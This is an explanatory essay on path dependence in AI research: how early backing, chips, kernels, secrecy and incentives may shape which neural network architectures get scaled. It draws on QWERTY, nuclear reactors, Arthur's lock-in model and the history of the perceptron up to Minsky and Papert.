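# Path dependence in AI research and the influence of large laboratories on which architectures are built at scale

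## What path dependence means for AI architectures

An AI model's architecture determines which operations the model applies to its input and in what order. Almost all of the largest language models of 2026 use some version of the transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017, and most of the others keep some of its parts. One common explanation is that the transformer is the best design anyone has found, so competing laboratories would have arrived at it, or something close to it, whoever had moved first. The other is that early backing brought it chips, software, trained people and money that its rivals never received, and that some of those rivals might have done as well or better with the same support.

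Since the 1980s, economists studying path dependence have argued over whether technologies win on merit or because of early backing, mostly using the examples of typewriters, video recorders and power stations. Forecasters of the route to advanced AI face a similar question about architectures. If merit alone decides which architecture wins, they can concentrate on the designs, but if early backing decides, they also need to know what a few large laboratories plan to fund.

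### Why a large training run is a bet on one design

An architecture produces no useful behaviour until training sets its parameters, the very large number of adjustable values it contains. During training, a language model predicts what comes next in a stretch of text. Backpropagation, a procedure for tracing errors back through the network, works out how much each parameter contributed to the mistake. Training then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the mistake, and the cycle repeats over an enormous body of text. The choice of architecture affects the quality of the final model. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) points out that it also determines what kind of data a system can take in, how much computation it needs in use, and which products it can serve.

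Training a large model requires thousands of accelerators (chips that perform many arithmetic operations in parallel) running together for weeks or months. Researchers compare designs cheaply on small models, but the design that performs best in small models may not perform best in large ones. A laboratory also cannot simply move the parameters it has paid to train into a different architecture. It therefore has to commit most of the money for a new design before it knows how well that design will perform at scale.

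Suppose a training run on the incumbent architecture, the one most large models already use, is certain to produce a model worth 100. A run on a challenger has a one in four chance of producing a model worth 200 and otherwise produces nothing, so its expected value is 50. A laboratory with money for only one run will choose the incumbent, and nobody will find out whether the challenger would have worked.

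### Path dependence, increasing returns and lock-in

Path dependence is a process in which early events, even small ones, change which outcome comes about later. The economic historian Paul David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, stressed that these events may be remote in time and largely matters of chance. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, give a mathematical counterpart. Imagine a series of choices between two options, A and B. Let P(n) be the probability that A wins the nth choice, and let E(n) be the option that actually won it. The process is path dependent if

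P(n+1) = f(P(n), E(n), E(n−1), …, E(1)),

so that the odds at each step depend on what earlier choosers did. If the earlier choices drop out of the function, the process is path independent. (Machine-learning researchers also use "path dependence" of a single training run, where random starting values or the order of the data can affect what one model learns, which is a different matter.)

An option has increasing returns when it becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. David illustrated this with an urn that starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. The chance of drawing red starts at one half, then rises to two thirds after one red draw and three quarters after two. In this version, the shares settle at an unpredictable proportion, and both colours usually remain. With stronger reinforcement,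 one colour's share approaches 100 percent, but which colour depends heavily on the first few draws.

Klinger and colleagues list several things that can produce this reinforcement in a technology. One is high development costs that a producer pays only once. Another is that each user benefits when other people use the technology too. A third is investment in complements, meaning the skills, infrastructure and compatible products that a design needs to succeed. Popular designs attract complements, which make them more popular still.

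Lock-in is a state in which each actor would lose more than it gained by switching alone, even if the alternative would serve all of them better. The online notebook *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* describes it as a Nash equilibrium that is not Pareto-efficient. No one profits by moving alone, but some other arrangement would help at least one person and hurt nobody. Durability alone is a weaker constraint. Puffert's encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* notes that a firm may keep an obsolete machine because it has already paid for it, but that this effect ends when the machine wears out. Railways, by contrast, have replaced all their early nineteenth-century track and rolling stock but still use the early gauge, because new track and new wheels must fit the equipment already in use.

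### The QWERTY keyboard

David's main example was the typewriter. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a patent on a writing machine in 1867. Its typebars, the metal arms that carried the letters, jammed when a typist struck them in quick succession, so Sholes rearranged the keys to reduce jams. The gun maker Remington took on the machine in 1873 but sold few. David estimated that the United States had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rival firms soon built typewriters without typebars, some with a home row of ten letters that could spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of these typebar-free machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

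David's explanation is touch typing. It arrived in the late 1880s, and teachers first taught it on Remington's layout. Offices wanted machines that trained typists could use, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout. Retraining typists was expensive and changing the keys on new machines was becoming cheap, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. David also called QWERTY the wrong system, citing wartime US Navy experiments in which typists who switched to August Dvorak's later layout repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

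Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that there was virtually no evidence of QWERTY's inferiority. They set out the details for general readers in *Typing Errors* (1996), in the magazine Reason. In the Navy study, 14 typists who retrained on Dvorak's keyboard improved by 75 percent, while 18 who retrained on QWERTY improved by 28 percent. But the study measured the two groups differently, and the economists calculated that one of the differences alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent, had reportedly run the experiment himself. A later trial for the General Services Administration, a US government agency, found that ten typists retraining on Dvorak needed well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. With further training, they improved more slowly than a matched group did on QWERTY.

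This is strong evidence against a large loss, but weaker evidence against David's account of how QWERTY won. Puffert notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered the point about typing schools. They argued that rival manufacturers could have trained typists themselves, but offered no evidence that any did so in the years that mattered. The keyboard case therefore makes it plausible that an early lead in trained people can settle a contest between designs of similar quality, but nobody has used it to show that such a lead can keep out a much better design.

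### Nuclear reactors

Nuclear reactors are a closer parallel to AI, because a single powerful customer did much of the early development. Most of the world's power reactors are light-water designs, which use ordinary water to carry away heat. In *Nuclear Power Reactors*, Robin Cowan (1990) wrote that experts consider light water inferior to other technologies, and traced its dominance largely to early adoption and heavy development for naval use. Submarines needed a compact and reliable power source, while electricity companies have somewhat different needs.

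NEI Magazine's *Pressuring light water* reports that in the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, partly because they suited producing plutonium for weapons. The military then turned to propulsion, and Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the US Navy's programme, pressed for pressurised light water. A sodium-cooled rival looked attractive on paper but proved unreliable aboard the submarine USS Seawolf. After the Navy chose light water, operators gained experience with it and regulators wrote their rules around it.

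The Navy had a good reason for its choice. Path dependence came in afterwards, when a civilian market with different needs inherited the light water reactor. How much that market lost is uncertain. The magazine lists inefficient use of fuel and poor handling of waste as drawbacks of light water, but no one developed the alternatives equally and then compared them. In Cowan's later model of this problem, which Liebowitz and Margolis summarise, each trial of a technology improves it through experience and reduces uncertainty about its merits. A neglected technology is therefore both less developed and less well understood, and a buyer who avoids it may be acting sensibly. The same applies to an architecture that no one has trained at scale.

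### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis complained that writers on path dependence moved too easily from "history mattered" to "the market failed". They proposed three degrees of path dependence, based on the losses the early choice caused and what people knew when they made it. The AI examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Degree | Definition | AI illustration |
|---|---|---|
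| First | The early choice has lasting effects, but no better path was available | Two architectures are equally good; a laboratory picks the one its engineers know, and others follow |
| Second | The choice looks wrong in hindsight, but no one could have known at the time | All the evidence favours one architecture; years later, larger runs reveal that a discarded rival improves faster with size |
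| Third | A better outcome was known and feasible, and people still failed to reach it | Laboratories know that a trial of a rival would pay for the field as a whole, and could share its cost, but none of them arranges it |

The invented numbers used earlier can illustrate how an avoidable, third-degree loss could arise. Suppose there are ten laboratories, and if the challenger works, all ten can copy it for their next model and gain 100 each. A laboratory considering the trial would give up 50 in expected value now and expect to recover 25 later, so it declines. If it had run the trial, the expected net gain across all ten laboratories would have been 200 (ten times 25, minus 50).

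Liebowitz and Margolis regard such cases as rare, since an avoidable loss is also a profit opportunity. Someone who knows that a technology is better can buy it, subsidise its first users and recover the money once it has spread. In the example, a laboratory that could keep a successful design to itself, or charge others for it, might well run the trial. The outcome therefore depends largely on how quickly rivals can copy the design. Klinger and colleagues tend toward the opposite view. They cite work by the economist Daron Acemoglu, which argues that researchers have strong incentives to improve the dominant technology even when preserving an alternative would be better for society, because no single actor captures the benefit of diversity.

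Puffert objects that the cases that interest historians mostly involve poor foresight, so nobody was in a position to remedy them. This seems the more likely situation in AI too, because learning how a design behaves at scale often takes an expensive run. Economists may decline to call the result inefficient, but forecasters still have to account for it, because even a blameless mistake can determine which architecture the field uses ten years later.

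### Timing, selection and persistence

Saying that a laboratory "shaped the path of AI" can mean at least three things, which writers often conflate. The laboratory may have changed when an architecture was scaled (timing) or which architecture was scaled (selection). The field may also have then stayed with that architecture because switching had become too costly (persistence).

Showing that circumstances delayed an architecture takes different evidence from showing that they determined which architecture won. Klinger and colleagues note that many of the key ideas behind deep learning, which trains networks of many layers on large datasets, date from the 1950s and 1980s, but that researchers could apply them at scale only in the 2010s, when suitable hardware, software and data became available. This is good evidence that circumstances can delay a design by decades, but it does not show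 that a different design would have won under other circumstances. To show that, one needs a rival that was credible at the time and some reason to think it would have succeeded with comparable backing.

A design that wins by accident will not necessarily persist, because it can lose its place as soon as something better appears. AI researchers have changed their main approach before, from symbolic logic to the expert systems of the 1980s and later to deep learning, so whatever held those approaches in place was not permanent. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (Mabrok, 2026) argues, however, that peer review, graduate training and grant-making all favour work within existing frameworks. The paper concerns science in general and relies on historical examples, so it gives a reason to expect persistence in AI but does not measure it.

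### The case for convergence

The best-known statement of the opposing view is "The Bitter Lesson", a short 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training systems by reward). Sutton argued that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that use computation had far outperformed methods that build in human knowledge. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly built their understanding of the problem into their systems. This helped for a while but then held them back, as computation became cheaper and rivals using simpler search and learning methods overtook them.

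Applied to architectures, the argument is that many well-funded groups want the most capable model for their money, and a design that made clearly better use of the same chips would save its owner a lot of it. Thousands of researchers can afford to look for such a design with small experiments. A laboratory that prefers a worse design can waste its own budget, but it cannot stop competitors from adopting a better one, and it will eventually copy them. On this view, a laboratory's influence can speed up or delay the adoption of an architecture by a few years at most. The mathematics and the hardware determine which architecture is selected, and the transformer persists because its challengers have not been good enough.

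This is a serious argument, and the history of the keyboard gives it some support. It goes beyond Sutton's essay, which contrasts general methods with hand-built knowledge and does not compare neural network architectures. Two architectures may both be general and improve with more computation. The argument also takes the available computation as given, but chip designers and programmers work for the models that already exist. The computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for ideas that win because they suit the hardware and software of their day. If every laboratory tests new designs on equipment that favours the incumbent, they will tend to reach the same answer whether or not the incumbent is the better design, so their agreement alone is not enough to settle which explanation is right.

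## How a large laboratory's backing changes an architecture's prospects

If laboratories agree on an architecture partly because they share the same equipment, whoever first influenced that equipment may also have influenced the choice of architecture. How much one early backer can influence that choice depends on its size relative to other adopters and on how much each adoption helps the next.

### Arthur's model of two competing designs

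The economist W. Brian Arthur set out the standard model of this process in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, and published it in the Economic Journal in 1989 as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. In his model, adopters arrive one at a time, choose design A or B, and keep it. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and each earlier adoption of a design adds a fixed amount to its payoff. An observer knows everything except the order in which the two types of adopter will arrive, which looks to him like a series of coin tosses.

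Suppose, using invented numbers, that one type of adopter values design A at 10 and design B at 8, a second type does the reverse, and each earlier adoption of a design adds 0.1 to its value for both types. At first, each adopter chooses the design it prefers. Once B has 20 more adoptions than A, those adoptions add 2 to B's relative value, which cancels the first type's preference for A. If ties go to the leading design, everyone then chooses B, and its lead can only grow. A wins in the same way if it gets 20 ahead.

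Until one of these limits is reached, A's lead goes up or down by one with each arrival, with equal probability. Arthur describes this as a random walk with absorbing barriers. If A currently leads by d, then

P(A wins) = (d + 20) / 40,

and the contest lasts another (20 − d)(20 + d) adoptions on average. From an even start, each design wins half the time, after 400 adoptions on average.

If a large laboratory adopts A at the outset, on a scale that counts as ten ordinary adopters, A's chance rises to (10 + 20)/40, or 75 percent. If adoption brought no bonus, the laboratory's effect would fade, because each type would always pick its own favourite. After 1,000 more arrivals, A's expected share would be 510 out of 1,010, or 50.5 percent. Luck in the order of arrival would typically move the gap between the designs by about 32 adoptions, three times the laboratory's contribution.

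The example also shows roughly how large an advantage in merit such a push can overcome. If B is worth 1 more to every adopter, it needs a lead of 10 to win, while A needs 30. A's chance from an even start is then 25 percent, and the laboratory's ten adoptions raise it to 50 percent. If B is better by more than 3, even the people who like A choose B from the beginning, and the push has no effect.

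Backing has much less effect when it comes late. Suppose B has won with a lead of 20 adopters and another 100 have since joined it. A sponsor's backing for A would then need the effect of more than 100 adopters just to reopen the contest. Arthur drew a similar lesson about road and rail, where a small subsidy will not revive the loser but a large one may drive out the winner.

Arthur assumed that both technologies were open to everyone and that nobody promoted either strategically, so adding a sponsoring laboratory extends his model. He also assumed many adopters who each choose once, whereas frontier AI has a few very large adopters who choose again with each generation of models. These differences make it easier to leave an established architecture, but much of its advantage carries over because the software, chips and skills outlast any one model. Arthur also noted that two designs can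 share the market if the benefits of further adoption run out. This may matter for AI because software cannot push a chip beyond its maximum speed, so a mature incumbent gains little from one more adopter, while a neglected rival could gain a lot.

### Computing power for the decisive run

A laboratory contributes most directly by paying for the run that shows whether a design works at scale. Writing in a personal capacity on the blog Computer Architecture Today, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind called capital "the ultimate gatekeeper" of research. They argued that research is more likely to happen if it fits chips a company already has idle, while an idea that needs a new kind of chip may never be built.

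When a laboratory publishes the design behind a successful run, every later adopter benefits from the result. Leading companies now disclose much less. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, for instance, withheld the model's architecture and size. If a run is kept secret, mainly the laboratory that paid for it learns from it, so it has less influence on what others build. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a large laboratory tried a design and dropped it or nobody has tried it, so they may repeat a failed experiment or wrongly assume that an untried design has failed.

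### Kernels and the hardware lottery

The bonus of 0.1 in the model represents whatever each adoption leaves behind that helps the next adopter. In AI, much of this is software, such as kernels, which are low-level programs that each run one operation efficiently on a particular accelerator. An architecture that uses unfamiliar operations needs new kernels. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argued that such tools have often determined which ideas succeed in computing.

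Today's accelerators are best at multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. For example, MTIA-2i, a chip that Meta designed for its own data centres, has dedicated circuits for matrix multiplication and other common operations, plus general-purpose cores that handle a wider range of operations more slowly (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2026, *Triton for MTIA*). An architecture built from unusual operations may therefore have to use the slower cores, even if it needs less arithmetic in total than one that runs mostly on the dedicated circuits.

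The time a training run takes is roughly the amount of arithmetic divided by the speed the chip actually reaches, and that speed is the chip's peak multiplied by its utilisation (the share of the peak in use). Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the incumbent runs at 45 percent of peak. A new design needs 30 percent less arithmetic but reaches only 20 percent. Relative to the incumbent, its running time is

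(0.70 / 0.20) ÷ (1.00 / 0.45) = 1.575,

so it takes about 58 percent longer. A researcher who compares the two by the clock will reject the design that does less work. It breaks even at 31.5 percent utilisation (0.70 × 45), and if better kernels raised it to 40 percent, it would finish about 21 percent sooner than the incumbent.

Whether anyone writes those kernels depends on the size of the training run. If the work costs $10 million, a university group with a $2 million run has no reason to pay for it, since it would save only about $0.4 million. A company with a $200 million run would save over $42 million. If the company then releases the kernels, the small group can use the new design too. A large laboratory can therefore remove an obstacle that would have stopped every small adopter, without changing the design's mathematics.

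As companies keep more of their best kernels private, fewer outsiders benefit from them. Public software will probably come to fit the architectures of companies that still release their models, and these may differ from the architectures that the most advanced laboratories use.

Hooker acknowledged that the main weakness in her argument is that it is hard to establish whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. A poor result on today's chips could be due to the hardware or to the idea itself. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) similarly concedes that the transformer's fit with accelerators does not prove that any alternative was superior.

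### Moving code between accelerators

In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023) measured how hard it is to leave the usual combination of chip and software. They studied PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, the three main software libraries for writing models. They took the 20 most-used functions from each library and a random sample of the rest, leaving 63 to 65 per library after exclusions. They ran each function's tests on a GPU (Nvidia's T4 graphics processor) and on a TPU (Google's own accelerator).

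| Library | Functions that failed at least partly on the GPU | Functions that failed at least partly on the TPU | Working functions that ran slower on the TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% | 100% |
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% | 96% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% | 8% |

About 81 percent of the PyTorch functions slowed more than tenfold on the TPU. Popular functions did no better, with 46 percent of PyTorch's top 20 failing on the TPU. JAX did well because Google's engineers had designed it with TPUs in mind.

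These results describe software from 2022 and early 2023. The tests also ran short functions one at a time, so startup and data-transfer delays affected the results far more than they would affect a training run that repeats the same steps for weeks. A tenfold slowdown in the test therefore does not imply a tenfold slowdown in training. The study is better evidence that code often failed to run at all when moved to a different type of chip, and that the chip a library was first built for made a large difference.

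More recent measurements are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a company willing to pay can now move code between chips more easily. Meta's engineers wrote a new compiler so that the company's MTIA-2i chip could run kernels written in Triton, a language previously used mainly for GPUs. (A compiler translates a program into instructions for a chip.) Zhu and colleagues report that 11 of 16 GPU kernels then worked well enough without a rewrite, three others needed small changes, and the most complex ones needed different optimisations. This is Meta's account of its own product, and few research groups could afford to build such a compiler.

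Code that runs correctly after being moved to another device can still run more slowly. *GPU Goldmines* (2026) found that matrix-multiplication kernels tuned for one device ran on others at an average of 69 to 82 percent of the best possible speed, depending on the device they were tuned for. Those kernels ran in web browsers, under conditions very different from a frontier training run. *Meganeura* (2026) compared a portable system with the chip makers' own libraries, using a score that reaches 1 when a program matches the best observed speed on every machine. On training steps, the makers' libraries scored 0.93 and the portable system 0.52, although a single invalid result accounted for 0.10 of that gap. On one common way of using trained models, the two were much closer, at 0.81 and 0.75.

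AI systems may change these costs more than better compilers do, because they can write kernels themselves. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on writing Triton kernels for 110 standard PyTorch operations on six hardware platforms. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, produced correct kernels for 92 percent of the operations on Nvidia hardware and for 83 to 96 percent on the other platforms. However, the work took 1.67 to 2 times as long on the other platforms as on Nvidia and used up to twice as many tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes). On one platform, the kernels ran at 18 percent of the speed of the existing versions, compared with 86 percent on Nvidia.

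Even on Nvidia hardware, the same agent solved only 68 percent of 50 specialised operations taken from vLLM, a program for running language models. A new architecture is likely to need kernels more like these than like the standard ones. Cheap automated programming therefore weakens the incumbent's protection but does not remove it, and newer models should weaken it further.

### Chip design

Software can adapt to a new architecture within months, but chips take years. In 2020, Hooker estimated that a next-generation chip cost $30–80 million and took two to three years to develop. A chip pays off only if its main use lasts more than three years, so designers concentrate on operations that already have large customers. A laboratory that buys many accelerators, or designs its own, can make its preferred operations worth including. Some companies have built chips specifically for the transformer.

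Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg describe the result as a loop, in which chips suit certain algorithms, those algorithms become dominant, and engineers build still more specialised chips for them. Researchers reinforce the loop by rewriting their problems as chains of matrix multiplications, which lets them use decades of optimisation.

Chip makers sometimes adapt their designs to methods that researchers favor. Hooker discusses pruning, which removes unneeded connections from a trained network. Chips in 2020 could not take advantage of some effective forms of pruning, but manufacturers were already working on support because researchers widely agreed that it was useful. Such support is harder to get when researchers cannot agree that an idea is useful until someone has built a chip for it.

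Secrecy probably affects a laboratory's influence on chip design less than its other forms of influence. A laboratory can tell its chip supplier what it needs without telling the public, and everyone else eventually buys chips that reflect those requirements. Outside researchers may then favor the same kinds of architecture as the laboratory without ever having seen its designs.

### Papers, released models and trained people

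A detailed paper saves the next group much of the work of learning how to train a design. Releasing a model's weights (its trained parameters) helps more, because people can use the model without paying for a training run, which gives them a reason to improve the software around it. DeepSeek's V4 model, for example, uses an unusual form of attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different parts of its input. Zang and colleagues note that it needs kernels that standard libraries lack. Anyone who writes these kernels to run V4 also reduces the work needed for the next model that uses the same mechanism.

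As the most advanced companies publish less, those that release weights gain influence over what outsiders build on. Universities and small firms could end up improving one family of designs while the richest laboratories train another.

People carry knowledge that papers leave out, such as which settings make a large run unstable and which shortcuts fail. Meta's experience is a small example of how much existing skills matter. Before adopting Triton, its engineers created KNYFE, a kernel language for the company's chips that matched the speed of expert-written code. They abandoned it partly because only the most experienced programmers could cope with its unfamiliar syntax. Typewriter makers similarly adopted QWERTY to suit trained typists.

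A laboratory that trains hundreds of engineers on one architecture creates a workforce for it. When papers were detailed, outsiders could learn much of what these engineers know by reading. Now a rival may have to hire one of them, so the knowledge spreads more slowly and mostly among companies that can match their salaries.

### Benchmarks and imitation

Benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, can unintentionally favour established architectures. Test designers tend to choose problems that current models can partly solve, and reviewers then expect results on those tests. A design with a different advantage, perhaps low energy use, gets little credit until someone measures that advantage. A large laboratory can change this by building a new test or announcing a striking score on an old one. Companies still publish scores for models whose designs they conceal. These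 scores promote the company, but researchers can learn little from them about which architecture was responsible.

Rivals and investors also treat a large laboratory's choice as evidence. Imagine a small laboratory that starts with no view on whether A or B is better. It sees a large competitor choose A, and believes that the competitor's tests pick the better design 70 percent of the time. Its own tests favour B but are right only 60 percent of the time. The probability that A is better is then

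(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 61 percent,

so the small laboratory sensibly copies its competitor against its own results. If nine others in the same position do the same, ten small laboratories will have adopted A even though the tests of all ten favoured B. An outsider who counts the adopters will greatly overestimate the evidence for A.

Investors have a further reason to follow, because a start-up's value depends on what others will use. In his 1989 article, Arthur found that rational expectations about later adopters' choices can make lock-in worse. In his working paper, he wrote that such expectations could become self-fulfilling even if they rested on very little. Secrecy makes exact copying harder, but it may also make people rely more on the little they can observe. If investors know only that the most successful companies use "some kind of transformer", they will still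 count it against a start-up that does not use one.

### Why researchers neglect alternatives

*Diversity and Technological Progress* (Acemoglu, 2011) models researchers' preference for the dominant technology. In the model, researchers profit immediately from improving today's technology, but they earn nothing from improving an alternative until it comes into use. By then, someone else has probably built on their improvement and taken the profit.

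Suppose a researcher can gain 10 by refining the incumbent. An alternative would be worth 30 to society if the field eventually switched to it, and there is an even chance of that, so its expected value to society is 15. If there is also an even chance that a later inventor captures the reward, the researcher expects only 7.5 from the alternative and refines the incumbent instead. In Acemoglu's model, differences among researchers partly correct this, because some will pursue an unpopular line that they believe in or enjoy.

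Kevin Bryan and Jorge Lemus studied a related problem in *The Direction of Innovation* (2017). In their model, firms fail to capture the full value of their inventions and also race one another towards easy projects. Suppose one laboratory is already working on a refinement worth 10 and will certainly finish it. A second laboratory that joins the race has an even chance of finishing first, so it expects to gain 5, although its effort adds almost nothing to the field. If it instead worked on an alternative with a one in three chance of producing something worth 12, it would expect to gain only 4, so it joins the race even though all of that 4 would have been new value for the field.

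Subsidies and property rights are possible remedies, but both are hard to design. Arthur considered giving early explorers of a technology a right to compensation from later users. If the right covers only a narrow variant, latecomers can easily avoid it, but if it covers a whole technology, it discourages others from exploring. A patent on one form of attention, or on attention in general, would have the same problem.

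### When competition corrects the choice

The case for convergence implies an objection to these models. If a better architecture gives a laboratory an edge over its rivals, competition should reward the exploration that the models predict will be missing. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg present a version of this argument, though they do not fully accept it. In their version, if everyone uses the same hardware, ideas compete on more equal terms, and every improvement to that hardware helps all of them.

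Ideas compete on equal terms only if they suit the hardware, but many improvements do. Competition works well when a new design runs fast on existing chips and a small experiment predicts the result of a large run. A laboratory can then test the change inexpensively, and its rivals have little reason to ignore it. This probably explains why laboratories readily adopt modifications to the transformer, and it means that a large advantage is unlikely to go unnoticed for long if small experiments can detect it.

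Whether a laboratory tries a more distant design depends largely on how long it could keep the advantage of a discovery. In the earlier example of ten laboratories, trying the challenger meant giving up 50 in expected value for an expected gain of 25 on the laboratory's next model. If the laboratory could keep the full benefit for three models, it would expect to gain 75 and would run the trial. If rivals copied the design after one model and competition passed the later gains on to customers, it would expect only 25 and would decline. Secrecy therefore encourages a laboratory to explore, but also prevents others from learning from the result.

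Competition is least reliable at finding a better design when that design needs new kernels, a different chip and a very large training run before its advantage appears. One company would have to finance all three for an uncertain reward, or persuade its suppliers to share the risk. Companies such as Google and Meta, which both train models and design chips, can do this more easily than a laboratory that rents its hardware. But they also have more invested in the architecture that their existing chips and software support.

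## Neural networks from the perceptron to ImageNet, 1958 to 2013

Neural networks may be the longest-running example of a design that could not succeed until the right chips and a large enough training run were available. A neural network consists of simple connected units and learns by adjusting the strengths of the connections. The term covers a family of architectures, including the transformer. Researchers took up the idea with enthusiasm in the late 1950s, largely dropped it in the 1960s, revived it in the 1980s and lost interest again in the 1990s. Since the early 2010s, neural networks have displaced most other approaches to AI.

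The main rival to neural networks was symbolic AI, in which programmers write down knowledge as symbols and rules, and a computer reasons from them. Symbolic AI had most of the money, the programming languages and the prestige from the mid-1960s to the 1980s. Historians dispute whether this support held neural networks back, or whether they would have failed anyway on the computers of the time.

### Rosenblatt's perceptron

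Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, developed the perceptron under a contract with the US Office of Naval Research (ONR). *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) describes a "retina" of sensory points that switch on or off in response to an image. The points send signals through random connections to association units. Some signals excite a unit and others inhibit it, and the unit fires if their sum reaches a threshold. The association units then drive a set of response units, which compete until one suppresses the others.

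In the 1958 design, an association unit has a "value", the strength of the signals it sends, which grows when the unit is active. The machine's first response to an image is random, but strengthening the active units makes the same response more likely when the image appears again. Rosenblatt compared several versions of this rule. In the simplest, an active unit gains a fixed amount and keeps it. In another, active units gain at the expense of inactive ones, so their total value stays constant.

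Textbooks now teach a later rule that learns from mistakes. Take a single unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. The unit has weights w₁ and w₂ and an adjustable constant b, and its output y is 1 if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0

and 0 otherwise. If t is the correct answer, the rule makes these changes after each example:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + (t − y)xᵢ and b ← b + (t − y).

The rule changes nothing when the unit answers correctly. Suppose the unit has to learn "or", meaning it should output 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1. If w₁, w₂ and b all start at zero and the examples arrive in the order (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1), the rule makes four corrections over three passes and settles on w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1 and b = 0. Mathematicians proved in the early 1960s that if some setting of the weights gives all the right answers, this rule will find one after a finite number of corrections.

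Dobson and Mosteirin (2025) note in *perceptron* that Rosenblatt's group simulated the perceptron on a digital computer before building it in hardware. The machine, the Mark I, had 400 light sensors in a 20-by-20 grid and 512 potentiometers (adjustable resistors). Newspapers predicted machines that would walk, talk and be conscious of their own existence. Rosenblatt later complained that reporters had shown the discretion of "a pack of happy bloodhounds", although he made some bold predictions himself. Rosenblatt (1962) insisted that the perceptron was primarily a model of the brain, not an invention for recognising patterns.

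### Why one layer cannot compute XOR

"Exclusive or", or XOR, is a small change from "or": the output should be 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1. The four possible cases put these conditions on the weights:

| Inputs (x₁, x₂) | Correct output | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | b ≤ 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | w₁ + b > 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | w₂ + b > 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 |

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Adding the first and fourth gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. Both cannot be true, so no choice of weights works. Geometrically, the four cases are the corners of a square. The unit divides the square with one straight line, but no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other.

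A second layer solves the problem. One unit computes "or", another computes "and", and a third fires if the first is on and the second is off. Researchers in the 1960s knew this and could set the weights of such a small network by hand, but they had no efficient way to train a large one.

### What Minsky and Papert proved, and what they guessed

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons* in 1969. Their analysis went beyond the XOR problem. Rosenblatt's machine had a layer of fixed association units in front of the adjustable weights, and it could compute XOR if one of those units happened to fire only when both inputs were on. Minsky and Papert therefore asked how much of the image an association unit has to take in.

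XOR is the smallest case of parity, which is whether an odd number of points are on. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one association unit depends on every point of the retina. They also studied connectedness, which is whether a figure is in one piece, and proved that the number of points a single unit must depend on grows without limit as the retina gets larger. A conventional computer handles both problems easily by working through the points one at a time.

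These theorems still hold, but they do not cover networks with several layers of adjustable weights. For such networks, Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They considered it an important research problem to confirm or reject this judgement, and allowed that someone might find a powerful learning theorem for the multilayered machine.

Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in a 1970 review that the book dealt with a machine no perceptron enthusiast would consider typical. He admitted that work on four-layer perceptrons had been difficult, but thought their potential was mostly unexplored. Neither side had a proof about multilayer networks.

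### Whether the book ended the research

The sociologist Mikel Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved for his doctoral thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991). Of the three groups he thought could have answered Minsky and Papert's book, only Rosenblatt's was still working on perceptrons when it appeared. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had moved into signal processing for antennas and telephone systems a few years earlier. The Stanford Research Institute's group gave up in 1966, when the money for its Minos machine ran out, and turned to robotics based on symbolic AI. These dates do not fit the popular story that the book killed the field. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) repeats that story in a brief history, saying that researchers largely abandoned perceptrons when Minsky and Papert showed they could not compute XOR.

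Minsky and Papert may have contributed to this decline before they published, since many of their arguments were well known by the mid-1960s. They later recalled being motivated partly by the belief that neural networks were taking money and effort that other work deserved.

Military funding had also begun to shrink. Marvin Denicoff, who handled AI funding at ONR, told Olazaran that well before the book came out, Rosenblatt had failed to win larger grants. Denicoff put ONR's funds at $40,000 to $50,000, whereas the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), also part of the Pentagon, could spend hundreds of thousands or even millions. ARPA chose to fund symbolic AI. ONR kept paying for some of Rosenblatt's smaller projects, but not for the large perceptrons he wanted to build.

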